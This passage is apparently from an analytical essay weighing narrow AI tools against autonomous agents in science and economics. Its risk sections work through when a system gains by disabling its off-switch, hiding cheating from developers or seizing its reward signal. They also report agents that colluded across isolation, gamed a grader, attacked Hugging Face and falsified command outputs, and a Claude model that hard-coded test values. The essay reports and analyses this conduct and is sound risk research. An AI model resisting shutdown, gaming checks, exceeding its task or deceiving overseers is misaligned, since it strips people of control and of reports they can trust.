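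The benefit to experimenters may also be temporary. Much of the growth that Mohnen and Gans found came from structures that show a protein in a new shape or attached to another molecule. AlphaFold 2 complements the experiments that find these structures because it can't predict them. AlphaFold 3 and Isomorphic Labs' engine are designed to predict how molecules attach. If such predictions become reliable enough that chemists stop checking them, the experiments that AlphaFold 2 encouraged could become less common.

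AlphaFold's effect on biologists is also a poor guide to other occupations. People almost always want a protein structure as an input to further research, so when structures become easier to get, they can do more of that research. There are also a huge number of proteins that nobody has studied, so researchers who save time on one can move to another. Translators' customers, however, usually want the translation itself, so a program that supplied it could leave translators with much less to do.

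## How much of AI's promised benefit needs full automation

AlphaFold made one step of biological research, predicting protein structures, almost free. But its record so far doesn't show how much of what people hope for from AI, such as cures, cheap energy and higher incomes, could come from tools and how much would require systems that do the work from end to end.

### What tools could deliver

Aguirre argues in Keep the Future Human that without AGI "we may lose surprisingly little". He says physics doesn't need artificial nuclear physicists because it already has human ones, and that biologists, chemists and medical researchers would gain enormously from powerful tools. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost".

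Barnett, the Mechanize co-founder, expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general agents that can substitute for workers in many jobs. He argues that medicine depends on other industries. If governments had spent more on medical research in 1925, hospitals still wouldn't have had MRI scanners, because the scanners need liquid helium and nobody had built the plants to produce enough of it. He therefore doubts that better medical AI alone would cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's disease.

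In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments and runs them, either by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do. He says people often mistake this for a tool for analysing data. He predicts that such systems could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that they could bring 100 years of progress in one. People might still work at the bench in his version, but the AI would choose the next experiment, a decision Aguirre wants to leave to people.

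Barnett's example is a good argument against relying on research tools alone but a weaker one against tools in general, because Aguirre would also allow AI tools in factories, hospitals and power stations, and people built the helium industry without any AI. To make the case for agents, Barnett needs examples of supporting industries that people with good tools couldn't build, or could build only decades later than agents would.

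The first Covid vaccines partly support both views. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, then needed eleven months to test it and obtain emergency authorisation in the United States. Design was a tiny part of the work, as Barnett would expect. But people did the rest several times faster than usual, mainly because governments paid in advance and companies ran stages in parallel instead of one after another.

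### The slowest part of the work

Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to machines that wait for people, also applies to a research project in which AI speeds up only some of the steps. If *s* is the share of the work that becomes *k* times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Suppose a drug project takes ten years: two to discover the molecule and eight for testing, clinical trials and approval. If AI makes discovery instantaneous, the project still takes eight years, which is 1.25 times as fast. If AI instead makes 90% of the work ten times faster, the project takes less than two years, which is about 5.3 times as fast.

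| What AI speeds up | Overall speed-up | Length of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery (20% of the work), to no time at all | 1.25 | 8 years |
| Half the work, to no time at all | 2 | 5 years |
| 90% of the work, three times faster | 2.5 | 4 years |
| 90% of the work, ten times faster | 5.3 | 1.9 years |
| 90% of the work, to no time at all | 10 | 1 year |

In this example, modest tools used at nearly every stage save more time than a perfect agent that does half the work. Aguirre therefore needs useful, mostly unglamorous tools for recruiting patients, running factories and preparing applications to regulators, not just a few more programs like AlphaFold. Barnett and Amodei face the same limit. If doctors have to watch patients for a year to find out whether a drug works, an agent can't finish in six months. Amodei's tenfold acceleration of progress is possible only if at least 90% of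 the work can be sped up.

If tools made 90% of the work three times faster and agents made it ten times faster, agents would save about two more years per drug than tools would. Both speedups are guesses, and the comparison between Aguirre and Barnett depends on them.

The formula also leaves out quality. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, so a tool that doubled the success rate would give patients twice as many drugs from the same number of trials, even if trials took just as long. Amodei adds that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only weakly. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Better discovery can therefore shorten later stages too, whether it comes from a tool or an agent.

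In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Ran Blekhman lists delays that neither full automation nor AI tools would remove. A successful grant proposal takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Mice need many months to breed, ethics committees take months to approve studies, and reviewers can hold up a paper for years. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them a hundred times faster saves less than 5% of the time. Blekhman thinks a funder who answered within four weeks would help most projects more than a model that analysed data ten times faster.

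He gives the example of Capable, a start-up that claims to go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform is the AI that designs drugs. The company's first large gain came from reorganising people. It saved most of the time by building its own animal facility, getting its procedures approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. It now wants to add robots, so it may automate more of the work later.

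### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists have applied the same reasoning to whole countries. In a "weak-link" model, tasks depend on one another, and those that improve most slowly hold back total output. According to a review by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), also called *AI in Science*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti found that automation would eventually accelerate growth, but that output would be only 4% above its usual path after 20 years and 19% above after 40. That is about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year in the first two decades and 0.7 in the next two.

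In the other result, Jones calculated that if machines did all cognitive work with infinite productivity, output would rise by just 50%. Cognitive work makes up about a third of the American economy, and the bottleneck formula with *s* = 1/3 and infinite *k* gives the same increase, a factor of 1.5. This is discouraging both for people who expect better research tools to make a country rich quickly and for companies that plan to automate every office, because most of the work would still be in places such as building sites, kitchens and hospital wards.

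According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon*, in many growth models the economy grows by 20% a year or more once machines can do everything. People no longer limit output in these models, because machines can build more machines and the economy can reinvest what they produce. At 20% a year, an economy becomes 38 times larger in 20 years, while at 2% it grows by about half.

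If these models are right, extremely fast growth is the only promised benefit that needs full automation, including robots for physical work. A country that automated 90% of its tasks might get only a small part of that growth. But someone could want most of the cures on Amodei's list without wanting or needing an economy 38 times larger. The models also usually leave out limits on land, energy and how fast people can build, so the 20% growth figure is better read as showing what happens when labour stops being scarce than as a forecast.

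Agrawal, McHale and Oettl expect human judgement to remain essential in science for at least ten years. They treat AI as a tool for searching huge numbers of possible ideas and designs, and divide research into asking a question, having an idea, designing a solution and testing it. Their model multiplies the productivities of these four stages to get the productivity of research as a whole, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. This is more favourable to tools than the bottleneck formula, where doubling the speed of a stage that takes a quarter of the time makes the project only 14% faster. The results differ because the model uses each stage's productivity rather than elapsed time. They also expect AI to help most in fields with plenty of data, and warn that experiments and clinical trials may delay results for a long time.

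### Research or ordinary work

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), Barnett and Ege Erdil, then researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, made the economic case against concentrating on research. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Using official figures and an academic study of public funding, they estimated that research and development (R&D) accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of this, or 20%. Roughly half came from capital deepening (giving each worker more equipment), and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

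They then compared the effects of more labour and more research on output. In the United States, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, which they think is around five times the effect of 1% more R&D. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They concluded that a company or society with AI that could replace workers would gain most by using it on ordinary jobs.

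Barnett and Erdil's second argument is that research is hard to automate. Of the 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone, such as writing papers and grant applications. Just one of those six was among the five most important tasks. Tasks that need more than abstract reasoning include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and running studies. Barnett and Erdil argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will be able to do most other jobs too, so they expect mass automation to come before automated science.

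The growth estimate depends on assigning past growth to separate causes, which is difficult because the causes interact. Much of the equipment firms bought after 1988 consisted of computers and other machines that earlier research had made possible. If firms had been able to buy only the kinds of machines available in 1988, each extra machine would soon have added very little. Counting that investment separately from research therefore understates research's contribution. Barnett and Erdil concede that the data may underestimate R&D's effect, but note that even if R&D caused all the productivity growth not explained by capital and labour, its effect would still be only half that of labour.

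Automating ordinary work can raise output once, while a faster flow of ideas can raise the growth rate for as long as it lasts. A one-off gain of 50% initially raises output more than an increase in annual growth from 2% to 4%, which Agrawal, McHale and Oettl would call transformational, but the faster growth overtakes it after about 21 years. Barnett and Erdil expect broad automation to raise the growth rate too, because a larger economy allows more learning by doing and more investment. Much of the disagreement is about how strong this effect would be.

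A more basic objection is that economic output is a poor measure of health. If a cheap pill cured a common cancer, spending on cancer treatment would fall and national income might hardly change, even though most patients would value the pill highly. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2003 that longer lives had been worth about as much to Americans over the twentieth century as all the growth in their other consumption. Barnett replies that the cure would also need factories, logistics and equipment from the wider economy. That is true, but it concerns how to get cures and doesn't justify a ranking that counts only income.

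Barnett and Erdil also make two points that help their opponents. They agree that technology that could fully automate R&D, and was used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. They also observe that most of the value of research goes to people other than the firm that pays for it, so AI companies will earn more from ordinary work. This is a convincing prediction about companies, but it is also a familiar reason for governments to subsidise research, since firms left to themselves will do too little of it.

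### Other fields with data and a test

How far narrow tools can go depends on how many problems resemble protein folding, which has a large archive of data, a precise goal and a reliable test. Weather forecasting resembles it closely. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was trained on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures. Anyone can test such a forecast by comparing it with the weather that follows. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI model alongside its physical one since February 2025. The AI model still starts from an estimate of the current weather that the physical model helps produce.

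Better weather forecasts are also useful almost immediately. A farmer or a grid operator can act on a forecast the same day without a clinical trial, so the formula's slow remainder is small. The benefit still depends on people being able to act, since a more accurate forecast of a hurricane's track won't save people who have no way to leave.

In genomics the conditions hold for some questions. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind introduced in June 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene is in a given type of cell. It did at least as well as the best existing models on 24 of 26 tests of how mutations change these measurements. It did less well with stretches of DNA that influence a gene from over 100,000 letters away, and Google DeepMind did not design it to predict an individual's health. Laboratories can measure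 gene activity in millions of cells, but they can't observe how the same person's health would differ without a mutation.

Biologists also want to predict how a whole cell responds to a drug or a genetic change. Bunne and Regev's *Beyond Representation* describes how new instruments can measure cells under tens of thousands of such changes, and how researchers are training AI models to predict the response. The measurements are a deliberate attempt to build the kind of archive that already existed for AlphaFold. But in 2025, when Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared seven deep-learning models with very simple methods for predicting the effects of genetic changes, none of the seven did better.

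Materials science has a clear test for whether a crystal is stable, because a standard physics calculation can estimate its energy, but a stable crystal is not necessarily useful. Google DeepMind's GNoME (2023) proposed 2.2 million new crystals and picked out about 380,000 as the most stable. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the crystals independently, which is good evidence that many of the rest can exist. But a battery manufacturer also needs a material to be cheap, safe and easy to make. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. The tool has produced many candidates, but chemists still have to make them and find uses for them.

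Researchers looking for Alzheimer's drugs have neither a large archive of examples to learn from nor a quick test. Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues counted 244 compounds that companies tested in people between 2002 and 2012. One was approved, and it only eases symptoms. A program can't learn much about success from a single example. Mice don't get the human disease, and a trial has to follow patients for a year or more to see whether their memory declines more slowly. A few later drugs modestly slow the decline, so the archive is growing, but very slowly. An agent would face the same lack of data. It could decide which data to collect next, which might be an advantage, but it would still have to wait for trial results.

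### When general systems do the research

The case for narrow tools was easier to make when general systems couldn't produce new science. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, almost all from one unreleased general model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That selection makes it impossible to calculate a success rate.

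OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, no person did any of the steps between the question and the manuscript for those papers. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat this claim as unverified until others can run the model.

Mathematicians have confirmed only part of the work. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) and later reports. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).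 Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable and some to contain serious errors. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and one formally verified (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

A Lean check is strong evidence, but someone has to make sure the code states the right theorem. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that its Lean proof didn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

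The clearest success came in November, when five outside physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. Edward Witten, who helped to formulate the problem, called the proof a "very important milestone" but doubted that it would change how physicists work. He also thinks a solution to the second half of the problem, which the proof doesn't address, is still far off.

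These results weaken the argument for narrow tools considerably. Nobody had to build a special program and a special archive for each branch of mathematics, as DeepMind and two generations of biologists did for proteins. But mathematical results are easier to test than those of any other science, and testing them needs no laboratory. The model's working alone also matters less than it seems, because people can check a proof no matter who asked for it. Mathematicians can use general models as tools too. Meta said in October that its Muse Spark had helped mathematicians write six papers solving five open problems, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) notes that they used an ordinary chat window.

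Human understanding is now the slow step in mathematics. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, a mathematician writes that a colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A machine-checked proof may be enough for mathematicians who mainly want theorems to use in other work, but those who want to know why the theorems are true have 722 manuscripts to read, which will take several years.

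Agents do worse where nobody can specify success in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both resulting pieces of research. A further run on one of the questions with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and the models are already out of date, but engineering was no longer the obstacle in these cases.

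In biology, agents so far do the parts of research that happen at a desk. Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, proposed a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and did in hours work that might take a team weeks or months. A reader of Blekhman's essay points out that the laboratory then replaced the cells Robin had specified with ones that were quicker to get. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that research institutes also use agents built on Claude for the analysis, annotation and coordination that can make projects take years. Aguirre's tools would have to cover these stages, and general systems seem better suited to them than another tool like AlphaFold would be.

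In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Albergotti (2026) expects robots to take over the physical part too, so that an AI system could plan an experiment, run it in an automated laboratory and use the results to plan the next. This would be close to Amodei's virtual biologist. It would raise *s* a good deal in early research, where experiments on cells take days, but would help much less with trials in people, because automation doesn't make their diseases progress faster.

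### The price of waiting

Aguirre argues that even if AGI offered something tools couldn't, people could wait until they knew how to build it safely, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". Whether this is true depends on how long they wait. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so about 7% of those now alive would die during a ten-year delay. Around a third would die during a 40-year delay, including most people who are now over 50.

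An illustrative calculation shows what the delay would have to achieve. Suppose full automation would bring cures that prevent a tenth of all deaths, and tools would bring the same cures ten years later. Waiting then costs 60 million lives. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so if the danger is a catastrophe that kills everyone,

break-even reduction in risk = 60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7%.

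Waiting saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points. The threshold would be lower if we counted years of life, because the cures would mostly save old people, and lower still if we also counted future generations. It would be higher if tools took 30 years longer or never produced some of the cures.

In 2024, Jones studied a similar choice and found that if extra income matters less to people the richer they are, they should accept very little risk of extinction for faster growth alone. They should accept much more if AI would also lengthen their lives, because they would then be weighing the risk of dying against living longer. Cures are therefore a far better reason to hurry than wealth. They are also the promised benefit that tools can come closest to delivering, since much of the remaining delay in medicine comes from trials, factories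 and approvals that people could speed up now.

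## Which dangers tools avoid and which remain

Waiting for tools to deliver the cures means more people die in the meantime, which is justified only if waiting makes a catastrophe less likely. Whether it does depends on which dangers tools avoid. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI risks by source: people misusing a system, a system pursuing something its makers didn't intend, or the combined effect of many systems on society. Sorting dangers by the system property that causes them is more useful for comparing tools with agents, because a tool avoids only the dangers that come from properties it lacks.

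| Danger | Property behind it | Do tools avoid it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system cheats or resists control to reach its goal | Autonomy over a long horizon | Mostly | Cheating observed; lasting loss of control inferred |
| Institutions stop serving people | Replacement of labour | Only if people keep work that others need | Inferred |
| Attackers get expert help | Ability in a dangerous field | No | Mostly inferred |
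| People rely on wrong answers | Errors that users don't check | No | Observed |
| Owners gain power over everyone else | Ownership by a few | Partly | Partly observed |
| Many tools together act as an agent | Automatic links between tools | Only if people stay in between | Observed |

### Why distant rewards can be dangerous

Suppose a system earns one point for every day it works, and after each day there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good. Over a task of *T* days, its expected score is

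(1 − 0.99^*T*) / 0.01.

The system could also spend two days disabling the switch and then work undisturbed. Assume nobody switches it off during those two days. On a ten-day task, it would earn 8 points instead of 9.6, so it should leave the switch alone. On a 1,000-day task, it would earn 998 points instead of 100. The two choices earn about the same on a three-week task. This is true whatever the points are for, and the system doesn't have to fear death.

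Gaining resources pays off in the same way. If the system can double its daily output by spending ten days getting a second computer, doing so is worthwhile for any task that would otherwise take more than 20 days.

Long tasks also give an AI more time to game the measure of success. That measure is some record, such as a test result or a bank balance, and changing the record may be easier than doing the work. A trick that takes 30 days to set up is useless on a 20-day task, so keeping tasks short rules out elaborate cheating, but it doesn't rule out quick tricks like that of the Claude model that wrote code to return the values needed to pass its tests.

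Developers can penalise such behaviour, but the penalty works only if they detect it often enough. Disabling the switch gains the system 898 points on the 1,000-day task. If developers deduct 2,000 points for each attempt they catch, and they catch 30% of attempts, the expected loss is 600 points, so an attempt still raises the system's expected score. If they catch half, the expected loss is 1,000 points, which exceeds the gain. The system can therefore also gain by hiding what it does.

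### How far the theory applies to real systems

These calculations describe a system that perfectly maximises its score, and researchers disagree about what they imply for real systems. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) measures the power of a position by how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible goals. If a position leaves three outcomes open, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1, the best is worth 3/4 on average. With two outcomes, the best is worth 2/3. Most goals therefore favour keeping options open, and a system has very few options once it is switched off. But an appendix proves that this is only a tendency, since a step that gains power can be a detour.

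*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some important truth in the idea that they will, but argues that the idea predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. That is plausible because smaller amounts of power help with fewer goals. Money helps with one goal and a security clearance with another, while control of everything helps with almost any goal.

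Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He argues that the fear of AI disempowering humanity rests on the very strong claim that a system would pursue power to the point of taking it from everyone else. In his view, neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish this, even if power is useful for most goals.

*Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the paper that introduced Scientist AI, concludes that agents are "inherently selected for self-preservation". The experimental evidence is less clear. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) measured how often the language model OLMo-3 showed behaviour such as self-preservation, resource acquisition, deception and resistance to oversight at different points in its training. The rate was 25.0% before reinforcement learning,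 rose to 46.1% near step 200, and fell to 11.8% by the end. In a preliminary comparison, the rate for the 32-billion-parameter version also fell overall, from 36% to 22%.

Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make a model seek power, although stopping at step 200 would have left the model with nearly twice the original rate. OLMo-3's training rewarded answers that software can verify. In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one participant expected the danger to grow as training depends more on outcomes, as developers measure those outcomes over longer periods, and as the system has to act through more of the world to reach them. The extreme example was a system trained for years on a company's share price. Nobody has published an experiment like that, so the effect of very long horizons remains an inference.

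### The case against long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. It defines these as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long period. The standard example is a reinforcement learning agent. In an example quoted in *Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a developer trains an agent to maximise profit on an online retail platform, with money as the reward. If people might one day withhold the reward, a capable enough agent has a strong incentive to remove their control over it.

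Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained a more formal version of the argument in an interview with the Center for AI Policy. It applies to an agent that forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and gathers information whenever that is worth the effort. The agent doesn't rule out in advance that it could get high reward by interfering with the source of its reward, can test this idea with little effort, and has some way of escaping human control. Such an agent would probably seize control of the reward signal. It would then keep using more energy to reduce the chance of interruption, because that chance never reaches zero. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

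The assumption about interfering with reward is the easiest to doubt. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they chose, even though rewards influence what people learn. Cohen admits that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. He expects the assumption to hold for capable reinforcement learning agents because a more open-minded search for reward works better in a complicated world. This is a reasonable guess about systems that nobody has built. Cohen described the language models of the time as weak reinforcement learners that owed their strength to imitating people. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of some models' training.

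Cohen and colleagues think testing would fail for the most capable agents. Giving an agent a real chance to escape is too dangerous, and a fake chance is informative only if the agent can't recognise it. An agent that does recognise the test has a reason to behave well until its release. Cohen says that a way of tricking agents could work for years, with hundreds of papers to support it, and then fail on the first agent that sees through it. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, calls for rules that anticipate "AI systems that cannot be safely tested".

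Cohen says some long-term planning agents would be magnificent rather than dangerous, but argues that nobody knows how to build those reliably. He has designed an agent that stays in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it earns during one conversation, which ends before the door opens. Like MONA, this design removes the incentive to pursue distant rewards. But the agent can't interact quickly with the economy, so most businesses would prefer one that isn't confined.

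### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was told to use a particular weakness in its target. According to the test's creators, this was impossible for about 30% to 40% of the targets, which they hadn't intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three investigators learned in six days at OpenAI.

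OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated. Some with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for others, and about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they found a way to produce the secret data that was supposed to prove a successful break-in. They could have submitted it for full marks, but they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the data. They spent days trying to fool this grader, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scoring worked.

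This closely matches the theory's prediction about gaming the measure of success, and there are also signs of resource-seeking. METR used AI software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The software classified nearly all of them as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as showing a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

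The agents did not always avoid interruption, and some deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn from the result. A few of these had concluded that they would fail anyway, so they had little reward left to lose, but others wrote that they wanted to help their peers. METR mentions that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain this.

Many agents noted that the attack was outside their assigned task, but this rarely stopped them. In at least 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents falsified command outputs, always in small, obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

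A security test can show what agents can do, but not how often they do it in ordinary use. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual filters against hacking. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, so the attack partly extended their assigned task. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the lowest number that "tens of thousands" could mean, only 6% used the message board.

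Some of these conditions can also arise in ordinary work, however, such as when an office worker gives an agent an impossible task and access to shared systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and finds that they often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention, 25 of which had elements of both overreach and deception. These counts can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many uses passed without incident.

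One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so. The reader is probably right, but the theory explains the danger in the same way. No one has yet observed an AI system taking lasting control away from people.

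### When nobody needs people's work

An agent that does exactly what its owner wants can still be dangerous by replacing people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments must keep enough people willing to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Laws and elections also protect people, but the researchers expect these protections to weaken once institutions can run without people.

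For example, if a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike could ruin it, so it has to take the strikers seriously. If it gets 80% from automated firms, the same strike costs it at most a fifth of its revenue. People could be replaced without any machine disobeying, because each firm and ministry would have its own reasons to replace them. Losses in one area would also make losses in others harder to resist, because people with less income have less political influence, and governments then do less to protect their income.

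Oil provides a partial test of this argument because it gives governments revenue that depends on few workers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive when a government depends less on its citizens. But Norwegians still do almost all the work in Norway, so it is a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

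Critics of the argument reply that people could use obedient AI to avoid losing power. Anyone with a loyal and very capable AI adviser could ask it which policies would leave them powerless, then vote or invest accordingly. People would also begin with all the votes and all the property, and it isn't obvious why they would give them up.

This reply works well for people who own shares or live in well-run democracies. It is weaker for people whose only asset is their labour, because good advice can't create bargaining power, and millions of well-advised people may still fail to act together. The outcome would then depend on whether they used their votes to secure a share of the wealth while governments still needed them.

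The whole process is an inference, and payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues showed no widespread job loss up to June 2026. Tools would prevent the process only as long as they left people with work that somebody needed. Enough narrow systems, each as good at one job as a driverless taxi is at driving, could take that work away too.

### Misuse and misplaced trust

A narrow scientific model can be dangerous because of its subject, even if it has no goals and takes no actions of its own. A program that helps chemists design medicines, for instance, might also help someone design a poison. In 2023, the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguished two risks. Chatbots might increase the number of people able to attempt a biological attack, while specialised design models might increase the harm that the most skilled attackers could do. Both are predictions. An attacker would still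 need materials, equipment and laboratory experience, and would be delayed by the same slow experiments that limit what AI can do for medicine.

Aguirre takes seriously the risk that a capable AI tool could help someone make a weapon in Keep the Future Human. Someone with enough money can already try to hire chemists to do this, but has to find people willing to do something plainly illegal. A capable tool could provide the expertise without involving anyone who might refuse. Aguirre thinks better safeguards may be enough as long as responsible organisations control access to the tool, but people can usually remove the safeguards from a model they can download. He would therefore restrict which models developers may release for download.

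This is awkward for supporters of tools, because AlphaFold's free database and public code let biologists everywhere use it. Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, was an attempt at compromise. Its developers published the model but trained it without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, which makes it less useful for legitimate research on those viruses.

People can also trust a tool's answers too much. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The chatbot took no action itself, and the lawyers remained responsible for the filing, but they didn't check whether the cases existed. Biologists get a better warning from AlphaFold's confidence scores, though some predictions with very high scores are still wrong.

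Mitchell and colleagues treat inaccuracy as a risk at every level of autonomy, and one that grows as people give up control. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a single answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, but 100 unchecked steps have only a 37% chance of all being right. Tools therefore limit how far an error can spread. Autonomy also adds dangers that barely exist for a program without access to other systems. For example, an outsider could hijack an agent and instruct it to send out confidential files.

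A chatbot can do harm through conversation alone, even if it can't plan for weeks. Aguirre expects companies to use AI for persuasion and for content that holds each person's attention, as they already do with social media feeds. He also expects more effective scams.

### Owners and assembled systems

The owner of a valuable tool decides who may use it and on what terms. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it withheld the code and offered a server with limits on use. Under pressure from scientists, it released the code for academic use six months later. But the maker of a tool that every hospital or bank depended on could demand much more from its users.

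Publishing models freely would spread this power, but it would also give more people the means to misuse them. Aguirre adds that free alternatives may do less than people hope, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems even though free ones exist. He suggests public or non-profit developers, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first.

Tools keep one limit on their owners' power that agents remove. A company or ruler with excellent tools still needs staff to use them, and those staff can resign, leak documents or refuse an order. Obedient agents would not do any of these things unless somebody had built them to. Full automation could therefore concentrate power far more than tools would, even with the same owners.

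The safety of tools also depends on how people connect them. Aguirre favours composite systems, which combine several components, none close to AGI, in ways that people can monitor. A composite system can lose this advantage if software passes results between components faster than anyone can follow. In less than an hour on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss. Automated trading programs contributed to the fall, although each had a narrow task and none was designed to crash the market.

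The Hugging Face attack shows how agents that each run for a limited time can together pursue a longer project. The agent that started the main message board had a limited budget. It passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Limiting each run to an hour therefore doesn't limit the whole system to an hour if later runs can read what earlier ones wrote. For such a system to remain a tool, people would have to control its shared memory and decide what happens between runs.

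### Whether tools would strengthen the first agent

Some people who worry about agents also worry about tools, because the first capable agent could exploit any excellent tools that already existed. Suppose people score 10 at planning and an early agent scores 4. If a new tool scores 12, people gain 2 points by using it and the agent gains 8. On this view, developers might do better to build agents early, while tools are still weak.

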